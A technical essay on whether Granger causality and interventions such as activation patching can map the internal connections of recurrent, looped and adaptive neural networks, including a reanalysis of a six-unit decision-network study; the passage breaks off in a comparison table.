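# Granger-style and interventional analysis of recurrent and adaptive deep networks

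## The question and the concepts it needs

The economist Clive Granger proposed Granger causality, a statistical test for time series, in 1969. One series X Granger-causes another series Y if the past values of X and Y together predict Y better than the past values of Y alone. Economists and neuroscientists use the test where they can record many signals but cannot easily see or alter whatever produces them. The units (simple computing elements) of an artificial neural network also produce signals that change from step to step, so researchers can record them and apply the same test.

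In *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity*, Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024) applied the method to a small simulated network that chooses between two options, and recovered most of its connections. They had not tried it on standard deep networks, which they call "inherently static", and pointed instead to a growing class of networks that adapt their inference along the temporal dimension of data such as text and video. They ran no experiment on such a network, so whether the method would find anything useful there remains an open question.

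The suggestion is to extend two methods to new kinds of network, and success with one would tell us little about the other. The first is lagged prediction, which means forecasting a unit's activity from the earlier activity of other units. It has been used on a recurrent model with six units and would now be applied to networks whose state at each step holds thousands of numbers. The second is intervention, which means setting an internal state to a chosen value and letting the network run on to see what changes. Researchers have developed this method mostly on networks that perform the same operations on every input, and it may not work on networks whose computation varies in length or route.

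Asadpour and Wong-Lin recommend Granger causality partly as an independent check for cases where tracking changes inside a network would be complex. The test itself needs a recording of every unit involved, which weakens that reason. It does let the experimenter avoid intervening, which helps a lot in a living brain but little in a computer program, where anyone with access can overwrite any number at any moment. In a program, the case for using Granger causality therefore depends on whether it finds something that interventions miss, or finds the same things with less effort.

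### Prediction from the past

The standard test compares two linear regressions. The smaller one predicts Y at step t from its own p most recent values:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + ε(t)

The larger one adds the recent values of X:

Y(t) = b₁Y(t−1) + … + bₚY(t−p) + c₁X(t−1) + … + cₚX(t−p) + η(t)

Here ε and η are the prediction errors. The strength of the influence is the logarithm of the ratio of their variances:

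F(X→Y) = ln( var ε / var η )

F is zero if the past of X adds nothing to the prediction, and ln 2, about 0.69, if it halves the error variance. On fitted data F never falls below zero, as *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) notes, because the larger regression can always match the smaller one by setting every c to zero. Chance alone therefore produces small positive values, so a significance test is needed to distinguish them from real effects. Asadpour and Wong-Lin used an F-test at the 5 per cent level and corrected for the number of pairs they tested.

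The coefficients do not vary with time, so the test assumes that the relation between the series stays the same throughout the recording. Statisticians call such series stationary. Linearity is less essential to the idea. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) gives a definition that applies to any prediction function. Series j is non-causal for series i if the function that predicts the next value of i returns the same result for every possible history of j.

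A railway crossing on a line with irregular trains shows what the test picks up. The bell starts ringing half a minute before each train. Past ringing improves the prediction of trains well beyond what past trains give, and so the bell Granger-causes the train. Suppose now that a sensor up the line starts the bell whenever a train runs over it. Conditional Granger causality adds the past of such a third series Z to both regressions:

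smaller: Y(t) from the past of Y and Z

larger: Y(t) from the past of Y, Z and X

When the smaller regression includes the sensor's past, the bell adds nothing and its measured influence drops to zero. Asadpour and Wong-Lin used this form, with all the network's other active units as Z. It partly removes shared influences, like the sensor's, and indirect ones, where X acts on Z and Z acts on Y. It can only account for recorded variables, so if the sensor isn't recorded, the bell still appears to influence the trains.

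Researchers also use neural networks to estimate Granger causality in outside data, such as the brain recordings that Sultan and Ombao (2025) analyse in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*. In that work, the network is a tool for the analysis rather than its subject.

### Setting a state instead of watching it

Ringing the crossing bell by hand is an intervention, and it does not bring a train. This contradicts the result of the unconditional test. Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, accordingly call a series that passes Granger's test only "potentially" causal. They define actual causality by comparing regimes. In the idle regime, a variable takes its natural value. Under an intervention, someone forces it to a value x*. The causal effect on another variable is that variable's average some steps later under the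 intervention, compared with its average in the idle regime.

Their definition requires that the forcing change neither the past nor anything else happening at that moment, and that it affect the future only through the value it sets. Economic policy rarely comes close to meeting these conditions. A program that overwrites one number in memory and then continues running meets both almost by construction, which is why interventions on artificial networks are so much cleaner than those on economies or brains.

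Prediction and intervention can nevertheless agree. Eichler and Didelez show that in a linear system with Gaussian noise, if the recorded series are enough to rule out hidden common causes, the effect of forcing a variable to x* equals x* times the coefficient of that variable's latest value in the best linear forecast. A regression then gives the effect without an intervention. But the proof requires each series to have a random component that the others do not determine, and a deterministic network does not obviously meet that requirement.

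In language models the usual intervention is activation patching, which replaces an internal state with one recorded on another input or at another step. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a typical case. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal states, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one state with its saved counterpart. A shift in the output from Rome towards Paris indicates that the state carries information about the landmark. Repeating the patch across layers and positions maps where that information is.

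Ablation is cruder. It removes or silences a component, often by setting its output to zero. A single state may reflect that the sentence is in English, reports a fact and concerns the Colosseum. Ablation disturbs all of this at once, whereas a well-chosen second sentence changes only the landmark.

Patching can also give a misleading picture of the wiring. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that needs the right signal from both A and B. Copying A's healthy state into a run on a corrupted prompt does not restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong, so A looks irrelevant. Copying A's corrupted state into a healthy run breaks the behaviour and reveals A's role. If either signal is enough, only the first patch reveals A's role. Patching in only one direction will therefore miss real connections. An ordinary patch also alters everything downstream of the patched state, so it measures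 total influence. Path patching lets the altered state reach only one chosen target, which separates a direct connection from one that runs through a third component. Conditioning makes a similar distinction in Granger causality, but by statistical adjustment rather than experimental control.

### Static, recurrent and adaptive networks

A static network applies the same fixed sequence of operations to every input, whether it is an easy photograph or a hard one. Han, Huang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Dynamic Neural Networks* that in most deep networks, both the order of operations and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed once training ends. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is also static in its plain form. It splits a text into words or pieces of words, keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state for each position in the text,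 and updates these states through a stack of layers. A mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones.

"Dynamic" has two quite different meanings here. A recurrent network carries one state forward and updates it with each new input, h(t) = F(x(t), h(t−1)). The decision network of 2024 is dynamic in the physicist's sense, because its activity evolves over time under fixed equations. Han and colleagues call a network dynamic when the computation itself changes with the input. They write that traditional recurrent networks "mostly follow a static inference paradigm", since these networks do the same work for every word whether or not the word matters.

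In an adaptive network, the amount or path of computation depends on the input. Some designs stop at an intermediate layer once an early prediction is confident enough. Others skip layers, or send each input to a few of many parallel branches. A recurrent network may also stop reading before the text ends, as the question-answering model ReasoNet does once it has gathered sufficient evidence. The phrase "along the temporal dimension" applies only to stopping partway through a text, not to stopping at an intermediate layer. The network's stopping rule is the criterion, learned or fixed, that ends the computation. Han and colleagues use a broader definition of adaptive networks that includes those that only re-weight their features according to the input. Under that definition, ordinary attention would qualify, so almost all transformers would count as adaptive.

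A looped model is a transformer that applies the same block of layers several times. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic form as

h(0) = P(x), h(r+1) = F(h(r)), ŷ = G(h(R))

where P prepares the first state from the input x, F is the shared block, R is the number of passes and G turns the last state into a prediction ŷ. Two language models of this kind differ a good deal in what they repeat. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ouro sends its state through its entire stack of 48 layers four times, while Huginn repeats only a core of four layers, with two layers before and two after that run once. Sixteen passes make Huginn 68 layers deep. Huginn also uses input injection, which feeds a representation of the original input into the block again at every pass. More passes can improve the answer with no change to the weights: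 Le and colleagues report that Huginn's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, rises from 58.5 per cent with 8 passes to 64.7 with 16, and then only to 65.2 with 32. Returns of this kind would fit a state that nears a fixed point, one that further passes leave unchanged, although accuracy could level off for other reasons. Looping alone does not make a network adaptive. If the number of passes is the same for every input, a looped model is as static as any other.

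A latent reasoning step is a hidden state fed back into the model as its next input, in place of a written word. Normally a language model uses its last hidden state to choose one word, and only that word returns as input. Coconut, the method introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), skips the choice and passes the hidden state on directly. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Peng and colleagues estimate that a word transmits about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers about 40,960, though the second figure is the state's maximum capacity, not a measure of how much information it actually holds. Le and colleagues do not count latent steps as looping, because the steps add positions to the sequence and do not by themselves repeat a block in depth. Latent steps are not necessarily adaptive either, since an experimenter can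 set their number in advance, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, does for each stage of training.

### Three orderings that could serve as time

The 2024 network had a single measure of time, milliseconds of simulated time, so "the past of X" had only one meaning. In a looped language model, "past" could refer to any of three orders: layers, passes through the loop, or positions in the text. A claim that one unit Granger-causes another has no definite meaning unless it specifies which order it uses.

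Layers are the least promising choice of time axis. Each layer has its own weights, so the relation between layers 5 and 6 differs from that between layers 6 and 7, and a regression with one set of coefficients has no single relation to estimate. The series is also short, with 48 points for one pass through Ouro.

Passes through a loop look more like the recurrence that the test assumes, since the same weights act every time. But Ouro's four passes give only four time points, and even Huginn's sixteen give so few that an experimenter would have to pool many inputs as repeated trials. The loop also receives no new input between passes, because injection supplies the same one again. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, found that updates within a looped block are small refinements, while the state drifts further from one block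 to the next. A lag of one pass is therefore not equivalent to a lag of one block. It would also be a mistake to read passes as moments in the world. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Looped World Models*, built a looped model that predicts how an environment changes. They state that the inner loop is not meant to represent physical time, and they index environment steps and loop passes separately.

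Treating positions in a text as time steps gives the longest series, with new input at every step, and is the natural reading of Asadpour and Wong-Lin's remark about texts. This works in a recurrent network because h(t−1) feeds h(t) directly. An ordinary transformer has no such link within a layer. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes the residual stream (the running hidden state to which each layer adds) as running only through the layers, not from one position to the next. Attention does connect positions, but a state in one layer reaches later positions only in the layers above it. So while a transformer reads a given text, overwriting a layer's output at one position cannot change the same layer's output at the next. A regression across positions within that layer could still find strong lagged prediction, but all of it would come from shared sources.

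A transformer processes all positions of a given text in parallel, layer by layer, so the order of positions is not the order of computation. When the model generates text, each word it writes becomes the next input, which lets the top layer at one position have some influence on the bottom layer at the next. A latent reasoning step instead passes the whole final hidden state to the next position, so positions form a true recurrence during these steps.

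## What theory says about lagged prediction inside a deterministic network

When a trained network is run twice on the same input, every unit takes the same values both times, apart from rounding. Economies and brains, by contrast, receive new shocks at every step, which the error terms in Granger's regressions represent. Inside a network, all variation comes from the inputs or from noise that the experimenter adds. (A randomly chosen word during text generation counts as an input because it is fed back into the network.) The Granger value is a ratio of error variances, so it depends heavily on the source and size of this variation.

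### How noise sets the value

Take a receiving unit y and a source x:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + c·x(t) + e(t)

The source x is white noise with variance 1, which means that each value is a fresh draw unrelated to the earlier ones. The noise e has variance s², and c is the weight of the connection. A regression on both y(t) and x(t) leaves only e unexplained, with variance s². A regression on y's own past knows nothing about x(t), because y(t) contains only earlier draws of x. Its error is c·x(t) + e(t), with variance c² + s². The Granger value is therefore

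F(x→y) = ln( (c² + s²) / s² )

With c = 1 and s² = 1, F is ln 2, or 0.69. Lowering s² to 0.01 without changing the weight raises F to ln 101, or 4.6. If the weight is then reduced to c = 0.1, F returns to 0.69. So F cannot rank connections by weight unless the noise is comparable across receivers, and when the experimenter adds the noise, their choice of noise level partly determines F.

Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, accept this dependence and defend it. Critics had complained that Granger values do not follow the sizes of the coefficients in the equations that generate the data. Barrett and Barnett reply that the measure concerns the reduction in prediction error, and that it stays the same when either series is rescaled, whereas the coefficients change. Similarly, doubling a unit's output and halving all its outgoing weights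 leaves the rest of a network unchanged, so a raw weight is not a good measure of influence either. But a wiring diagram is meant to describe the mechanism rather than the effect. *When Two Become One*, a critique of causality analysis in neuroscience, recommends using transfer entropy, the information-theoretic relative of F, only to test whether an influence exists, not to measure its strength.

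The coefficient a has dropped out of the formula. *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* treats this independence from the receiver's own dynamics as reasonable in a measure of what arrives from the transmitter. It holds in the example because x is white. If x has a memory of its own and the smaller regression contains only one lag, a does affect the value, as Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026) show in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*. They also derive a form that covers both cases. In the logarithmic version,

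F = ln( 1 + c²·v / s² )

where v is the part of the source's variance that the other predictors cannot account for. In the worked example v is 1, because nothing predicts a fresh draw.

### When no noise is left

Now remove the noise and let the source follow a rule of its own:

x(t+1) = b·x(t)

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + c·x(t)

Since c·x(t−1) equals y(t) − a·y(t−1), and x(t) is b times x(t−1), substitution gives

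y(t+1) = (a + b)·y(t) − a·b·y(t−1)

Two past values of y now predict the next one exactly, so adding x cannot improve the prediction. Both regressions have zero error, and F is the logarithm of 0/0, which is undefined. The weight c does not appear in the last equation, so the forecast from y's own past is the same whether the connection is strong, weak or absent. Changing only the number of lags can make F infinite instead. If the smaller regression contains only y(t) and the data come from many different starting states, its error is positive while the larger regression's is still zero.

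In a full network, too, a regression on the complete state has no error if it is flexible enough to express the network's own update. Leaving out one unit among thousands often adds no error, because the history of the others reveals what that unit was doing. *Causality Networks* (2014) states that a series determined by its own past can have no Granger cause, and connects this with Takens' theorem, which implies that the history of a single variable can sometimes reconstruct a whole deterministic system. *Causality indices for bivariate time series data* (2021) calls the missing condition separability, which requires the source to contain information about the effect that no other variable contains. Fully deterministic systems may not satisfy it. *Data-based prediction and causality inference of nonlinear dynamics* (2017) goes further and holds that the Granger test cannot be applied directly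 to deterministic systems.

*Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2022) gives a minimal example in which two variables copy each other at every step, so X(t) equals Y(t−1) and Y(t) equals X(t−1). Each is the other's only cause, but neither Granger-causes the other, because X(t−2) already determines X(t) and Y(t−2) already determines Y(t). When Yuan and Shou simulated two interacting species without noise, the standard software package for the test rejected the data as inappropriate. Rejecting the data is better than returning a result, because rounding errors could turn 0/0 into an arbitrary finite number.

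Yuan and Shou add that Granger signals can be very weak when a system has little randomness. This is consistent with the worked example, where less noise gave a larger value, because the formula with v separates two kinds of randomness. The signal weakens when noise in the receiver raises s² and strengthens when unpredictability in the source raises v. *Telling cause from effect in deterministic linear dynamical systems* (2015) traces the whole Granger signal to the source's own noise. In a deterministic network, s² and v shrink together, and their ratio may rise, fall or stay the same.

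One remedy is to add a little noise and see what happens as it shrinks to zero. *A note on causation versus correlation* (2020), which points out that Granger's test explicitly excludes the deterministic case, proposes this for a related measure, treating 0/0 as a limit, as in calculus. For F, the limit depends on how the noise is distributed across units. In a linear network whose only variation is noise of equal variance at every unit, doubling that variance doubles both v and s², so F is unchanged. This would explain why *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) finds values that do not depend on the noise variance in its chains, loops and trees. The limit is different if one unit receives ten times the noise of another. An experimenter who adds noise to a network must therefore justify its relative size at each unit, for instance by making it proportional to the unit's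 normal variation, though this is an inference and not a published result.

The other remedy is to vary the inputs. Cattafesta and colleagues did this with a deterministic physical system, a sound wave whose equation has an exact solution. That solution would not have held under random forcing, so they randomised the starting wave's amplitude and position. They recorded the wave at eight probes along its path and fitted one regression to the pooled runs. Running a network on many different prompts would give the same kind of data.

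In such data, nothing is random after the input arrives, so the error variance s² of a linear regression on the complete state measures only the part of the network's update that a linear formula cannot express. Receivers with strongly curved responses therefore show lower Granger values than nearly linear ones with the same average sensitivity to the source. A more flexible regression shrinks the error and brings back the infinite or undefined ratio, so the measure is useful only when the analyst's model has a suitable amount of error. This too is an inference, but it follows directly from the definition.

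Some tests are designed to avoid this difficulty. Convergent cross mapping, which Yuan and Shou review, tests whether the cause can be reconstructed from the recent history of the effect, since a deterministic effect contains information about what drove it. In their noise-free simulation of two species, it performed well when each had its own external driver but poorly when only one did, probably because the two species then moved in step. Units that all respond to one prompt could easily do the same. *Telling cause from effect in deterministic linear dynamical systems* offers a test that does not use prediction, but it fails if the coefficients of source and receiver are tuned to each other. Training adjusts all the weights of a network jointly, so one would have to check for such tuning before trusting the result.

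### Functions that change from step to step

Networks also may not meet the test's requirement of stationarity. *Intervention Models in Functional Connectivity Identification Applied to fMRI* describes the same problem in brain imaging, where connections may change with the stimulus. Its model allows the coefficients to differ between conditions.

Layers violate the requirement because each computes a different function. Passes through a loop share weights, but the state is still moving from its starting point, so variances and correlations at the second pass differ from those at the twelfth. In a nonlinear block, the best linear coefficients also change from pass to pass because they depend on where the states lie. The same problem arises across positions in a text. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, describes the transformer as a nonlinear autoregression whose coefficients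 vary over time.

The natural solution is a separate regression for each step, fitted across inputs instead of across time:

h(t+1, n) = B(t)·h(t, n) + error, for inputs n = 1, …, N

B(t) is a table of coefficients for step t alone. The definition of F allows this, and Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) note in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that their analysis also holds for non-stationary series. This approach also has a statistical advantage. Successive values in a time series are not independent trials, so Yuan and Shou compare a single pair of series to a medical study with one patient, but a network can be run on as many independently chosen inputs as the experimenter's resources allow.

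The larger regression may need many inputs. With a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, the size Zhu and colleagues used in their estimate, it has 2,560 predictors at one lag. With fewer than 2,560 inputs, it can fit every receiver perfectly, and the error variance is then zero simply because the predictors outnumber the inputs. Yuan and Shou warn that regressions with many variables miss real interactions even when a fit is possible, and that the usual remedy is to assume that few connections exist. A dense layer violates that assumption because each unit receives input from every unit before it.

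When B(t) is fitted across inputs, it describes how differences between inputs carry over from one step to the next, so its values hold for the prompts used and may change with others. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, make the choice of inputs part of their definition of information flow. They unroll a network into a graph with a new copy of every node at each time step, let each copy compute its own function, and track information about one specified message through the graph. They object that Granger-based tools do not specify what an influence is about, and they mention a feedback system in which the stronger Granger influence runs opposite to the message.

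The problem of vanishing errors returns when a loop approaches a fixed point. Each unit's latest value then predicts its next one almost perfectly, so both regressions have tiny errors and the ratio of those errors becomes unreliable. Only the early passes, where the state still changes appreciably, would give usable data. How closely real looped models approach a fixed point has to be measured. In an adaptive network, the inputs still running at a late pass are also no longer a representative sample of all inputs.

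Friston, Bastos and colleagues (2014), in *Granger causality revisited*, found a related weakness using simulated brain signals. Estimates from autoregressive models become unreliable when slow, nearly unstable patterns dominate the activity, because the data no longer determine the coefficients well. Estimates based on frequency spectra remained reliable, but they need a long series, and sixteen passes through a loop are too few. Friston and colleagues also report a failure caused by measurement noise. This problem is largely absent in a program, because its internal states can be read exactly.

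### Shared drivers, copies and unrecorded units

When an unrecorded common cause reaches one unit before another, it creates a false link from the first to the second, just as a crossing bell predicts a train without causing it. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* shows that transfer entropy without suitable conditioning also produces many false links in tree-shaped networks.

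Input injection adds a common driver of this kind to every pass of a loop. If one unit responds to the injected input at once and another only after several passes, the first predicts the second whether or not they are connected. An experimenter can control for this more easily than a neuroscientist can, because the program stores the exact injected values and the experimenter can add them to both regressions.

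Correcting for the injected input by conditioning on it can remove the variation that the test needs. If the starting state is also computed from the input, the input determines every later state, and a flexible regression on the input alone would predict every unit without error. A linear regression removes only part of the variation, and what remains is again a product of the network's nonlinearity. Variation that the input does not explain has to come from a random starting state or from noise added between passes. This is an inference from the structure of looped models, and an experiment could check it by comparing runs with fixed and random starting states.

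Duplicate signals cause the opposite error. If two units always take the same value and a third receives input from both, the past of one adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the past of the other. Conditional Granger causality is then zero for each, although cutting both connections would change the third unit a great deal. Barrett and Barnett defend the zero, arguing that a redundant variable has no independent influence, but an analysis meant to find connections would miss both.

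Partial copies weaken the signal to varying degrees, and Cattafesta and colleagues calculate by how much. They compare c²·v/s² with the value it would have if v were the source's full variance. In a linear system of two units, c²·v/s² is lower by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between source and receiver. Conditioning on more variables can only increase this shortfall. In their model of a signal passed down a chain of eight cells, the downstream cells hold delayed copies of the first cell's activity, and conditioning on them removes 36.6 per cent of its measured influence on the fourth cell at peak response. In resting-state brain scans, with regions grouped into networks, the average loss was 39.4 per cent when they conditioned on the receiving network alone and 73.0 per cent when they also conditioned on all the others.

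Their sound-wave experiment separates this effect from nonlinearity. As the waves grew stronger, the system's departure from linear behaviour rose steadily from 0.013 to 0.586 on their scale. The loss instead began near 47 per cent, fell to about 1 per cent where the wave steepened into a shock and neighbouring probes stopped moving together, and climbed back to about 54 per cent. The correlations between the recorded signals determined the loss. A network that represents one feature across many units should therefore show large losses even where its response is nearly linear.

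With two units, dividing the estimate by one minus the squared correlation undoes the loss. At a correlation of 0.9, this multiplies both the estimate and its uncertainty by about five, and when the correlation is near 1, the correction is useless. Testing groups of units, with a set of likely copies treated as one source, is more robust. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* and Barnett and colleagues both extend F to groups by replacing each error variance with the determinant of the error covariance matrix, which measures the joint spread of several errors as a single number. The determinant is zero if the receiving group contains exact copies, so an analyst would first have to merge them or reduce the group to a few independent directions.

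Recording every unit is in principle the easiest condition to meet, because a program can save everything. In practice, saving a looped model's state once per pass leaves out the layers inside the block, and following a single text position leaves out the earlier positions that attention reads. Yuan and Shou show that sampling every second step can hide a connection that sampling every step reveals.

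Eichler and Didelez work through an example in which a hidden series Z has surprising consequences. X3 drives X2, X2 drives X1, and Z drives X2 after one step and X1 after two. X2 also feeds back to X3. With every weight and noise variance set to 1, the best forecast of X1 from the recorded series is

X1(t) = 1.5·X2(t−1) − 0.5·X3(t−2) + error

The forecast's coefficients do not match the network's connections. The true weight from X2 to X1 is 1, not 1.5, and X3 has no direct connection to X1. The forecast still gives the correct effect of intervening on X3. Forcing X3 up by one unit raises X2 by one, and the total effect on X1 two steps later is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, as the true weights imply. Forcing X2 up by one unit also raises X1 by 1, but the forecast wrongly gives 1.5 because Z affects both series.

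Whether measurements can answer a causal question depends on the graph of connections, including the hidden ones. *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (2025) shows that one can decide this by examining a limited stretch of time instead of the entire past. Biologists seldom know the graph, but a trained network's architecture provides a coarse version of it, so an experimenter can ask before recording anything which effects the planned measurements could identify. Where hidden causes remain, *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* uses the differences that interventions create between conditions to infer Granger causality.

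### Transfer entropy and the Gaussian case

Transfer entropy does not assume a linear relation, which makes it look better suited to networks. It is the uncertainty about the receiver's next value given the receiver's own past, minus the uncertainty that remains once the source's past is added. Barnett and colleagues proved that for Gaussian variables it contains the same information as Granger causality. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance σ² is ½·ln(2πe·σ²). Subtracting the entropies of the two regression errors cancels the constants and leaves

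T(X→Y) = ½·ln( var ε / var η ) = ½·F(X→Y)

In the worked example, the connection transfers half a bit per step when s² is 1 and about 3.3 bits when s² is 0.01. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* concludes that nonlinear extensions of Granger causality add nothing when the data are Gaussian, because a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process must be linear.

The states of a trained network need not be Gaussian, and they cannot be if its units output zero for every negative input, as a common type does. For non-Gaussian states, a nonzero Granger value still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can also be nonzero when the Granger value is zero, so it can in theory detect connections that linear regression misses. Barnett and colleagues caution that transfer entropy is much harder to estimate. Estimates made by dividing the range of values into bins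 often fail to converge to the right answer, and they knew of no general theory for testing the significance of the result.

Determinism is also a problem for transfer entropy. If the receiver's next value is certain with or without the source, then for values sorted into bins both uncertainties are zero, and so is the transfer entropy, which is their difference. Linear Granger causality would be undefined in the same case. A zero is easier to misread, because it can be mistaken for a finding that there is no connection.

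### When prediction gives the effect of an intervention

The oldest objection to Granger's test is that forecasting a system does not show what would happen if somebody changed it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) repeats this objection, stating that such methods "lack the formal tools to reason about interventional changes". *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025) warns against reading Granger causality or transfer entropy as a physical mechanism. Barnett and colleagues, who defend the method, agree that only perturbing a system unambiguously identifies its physical causal structure. Friston and colleagues add that different parameter values in a model can produce the same correlations and spectra, so those statistics alone cannot identify the parameters.

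Prediction can still be evidence about causes. In Friston and colleagues' simulation of two brain areas with a single forward connection, Granger causality identified the true direction as long as the dynamics were stable and measurement noise was low. *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011) relates both Granger causality and the interventional notion to direct causality, and derives practical tests from the connection. The disagreement is therefore about assumptions, and Eichler and Didelez state theirs precisely enough that they can be checked against a network.

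The theory requires an intervention to be isolated, and overwriting a number in memory meets that requirement. Saving the full state and the injected input blocks every route by which a hidden cause could link the source to the effect. Economists usually can't meet these two conditions. Reading the effect off the forecast coefficient also requires a stationary Gaussian process in which every combination of the series keeps some variance of its own at every frequency. Economists can mostly assume this variance condition holds, but a deterministic network fails it, because exact copies violate it and so does any unit whose value the others determine.

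The failure weakens negative findings most. Under Eichler and Didelez's assumptions, a missing Granger link means that intervening on the source has no effect at the next step. Without independent variation in each unit, the link may instead be missing because another unit carries the same signal.

Adding independent noise to every unit at every step would restore the condition in a nearly linear network. But this is very close to one of the interventions Eichler and Didelez list, in which a variable receives a value drawn from a chosen distribution, so lagged prediction would then amount to running thousands of small interventions at once. The experimenter knows each random value and can regress the later states on those values directly. Because the noise is independent of everything else in the network, this regression doesn't need to condition on other units, and copies don't weaken it.

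For small changes, a program can compute the exact derivative of one unit's next value with respect to another's current value. Cattafesta and colleagues build their comparison measure by squaring this derivative, multiplying it by the source's variance and dividing by the receiver's noise. In a noise-free network, that division is impossible because the noise is zero, but the squared derivative times the source's variance still describes how far the source's normal variation moves the receiver. The derivative is accurate only near the state at which it was computed. Activation patching can insert a state far from that one, and neither the derivative nor a regression on small noise predicts what will happen there.

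## A Granger analysis of a small decision network

Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024) tested Granger causality on a network whose wiring they already knew. Atiya, Rañó and colleagues (2019) had published its equations in *A neural circuit model of decision uncertainty and change-of-mind* to explain how a brain might monitor its own uncertainty and sometimes reverse a decision. They took some parameters from earlier work and chose others so that the model matched behaviour and brain recordings. Asadpour and Wong-Lin call the network trained, but Atiya and colleagues describe no learning algorithm of the kind that sets a deep network's weights.

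### The network and a single trial

The network has six units, each representing the average activity of a population of neurons. It chooses between left and right, like a person judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting. The left and right sensorimotor units gather the evidence, with inputs proportional to 1 + ε/100 and 1 − ε/100, where ε is the evidence quality in per cent. At 0 per cent, the inputs are equal and the choice depends on noise. At 3.2 per cent, they are 1.032 and 0.968 times the average, and the accuracy curve that Atiya and colleagues fitted implies about 64 per cent correct choices.

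The two sensorimotor units inhibit each other. An inhibitory unit adds up their activity and suppresses the uncertainty unit, which in turn excites both sensorimotor units equally. Each motor unit accumulates the activity of the sensorimotor unit on its own side, and the two motor units inhibit each other. The equations therefore contain 11 connections between different units, out of 30 possible ordered pairs:

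- between the sensorimotor units, in both directions (2)
- from each sensorimotor unit to the inhibitory unit (2)
- from the inhibitory unit to the uncertainty unit (1)
- from the uncertainty unit to each sensorimotor unit (2)
- from each sensorimotor unit to its own motor unit (2)
- between the motor units, in both directions (2)

The network is multistable, meaning it can settle into more than one steady state under the same input. Normally the sensorimotor units have two such states, one for each choice. Strong feedback from the uncertainty unit temporarily replaces both with a single neutral state. When the feedback fades, the two choice states return, and noise can then move the network towards the option that had been losing.

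The recordings omit a seventh influence, an external inhibitory signal. This signal silences the inhibitory unit until 400 ms after the stimulus appears and the uncertainty unit until 500 ms. It also inhibits the motor units. When either sensorimotor unit reaches 35.5 Hz, the signal stops inhibiting the motor units and silences the inhibitory and uncertainty units again. It is therefore an unrecorded common driver, which can create false links.

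### How the analysis worked

Asadpour and Wong-Lin simulated 2,000 trials at each level of evidence from 0 to 100 per cent, and a further 10,000 at 0, 3.2, 6.4 and 12.8 per cent. They defined the rightward choice as correct and sorted trials by which sensorimotor unit reached 35.5 Hz first. They smoothed the activity with a 50 ms moving average, taking one value every 5 ms.

They fitted separate regressions in short sliding windows so that the relations between units would stay roughly constant within each regression. The windows lasted 75 ms or between 100 and 400 ms, and successive windows overlapped by 90 per cent. In each window they ran the conditional test on every pair of active units, using a standard criterion to choose the number of lags. They corrected for multiple tests with a false-discovery correction, which limits the expected share of chance findings among the links reported.

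They also aligned the trials in two ways, setting time zero either when the stimulus appears or when the decision is made. When trials are aligned to the stimulus, a single window can contain one trial that is about to reach a decision and another that is far from it. Aligning them to the decision makes the window cover the same stage of every trial.

### Which links appeared

With trials aligned to the stimulus, the analysis found links only when evidence quality was below 4 per cent and the window was 100 ms. In the window from 420 to 520 ms, it linked the inhibitory and uncertainty units to each other and both of them to the two sensorimotor units. Asadpour and Wong-Lin describe the links from the inhibitory unit to the sensorimotor units as correct, but the 2019 equations contain no such connections.

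With the trials aligned to the decision, a 100 ms window that reached 14 ms past the response showed many more links. In both correct and error trials, these ran

- between the inhibitory and uncertainty units
- between the two motor units
- from the inhibitory and uncertainty units to both motor units
- from the uncertainty unit to the left sensorimotor unit
- from the left sensorimotor unit to the left motor unit
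- from the right sensorimotor unit to the uncertainty unit

Correct trials had additional links from the right sensorimotor unit to the left sensorimotor unit and to the right motor unit. Error trials had an additional link from the inhibitory unit to the left sensorimotor unit.

The decision-aligned graphs have 25 strength labels, ranging from 0.05 to 1.0. The text describes the same number of links if "between" means a link in each direction. At a strength of 0.05, adding the source reduces the error variance by about 5 per cent, and at 1.0 by 63 per cent. The highest strength in the paper, about 1.9, is for the inhibitory and uncertainty units in stimulus-aligned error trials and corresponds to a reduction of 85 per cent.

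Asadpour and Wong-Lin then merged the graphs and concluded that they had recovered most of the original connections, along with some spurious ones. They give no count, but one can compare the links named in their text with the 2019 equations:

| Graph | Links named | In the equations | Not in the equations | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned to stimulus | 6 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Aligned to decision, correct trials | 13 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
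| Aligned to decision, error trials | 12 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| All merged | 16 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

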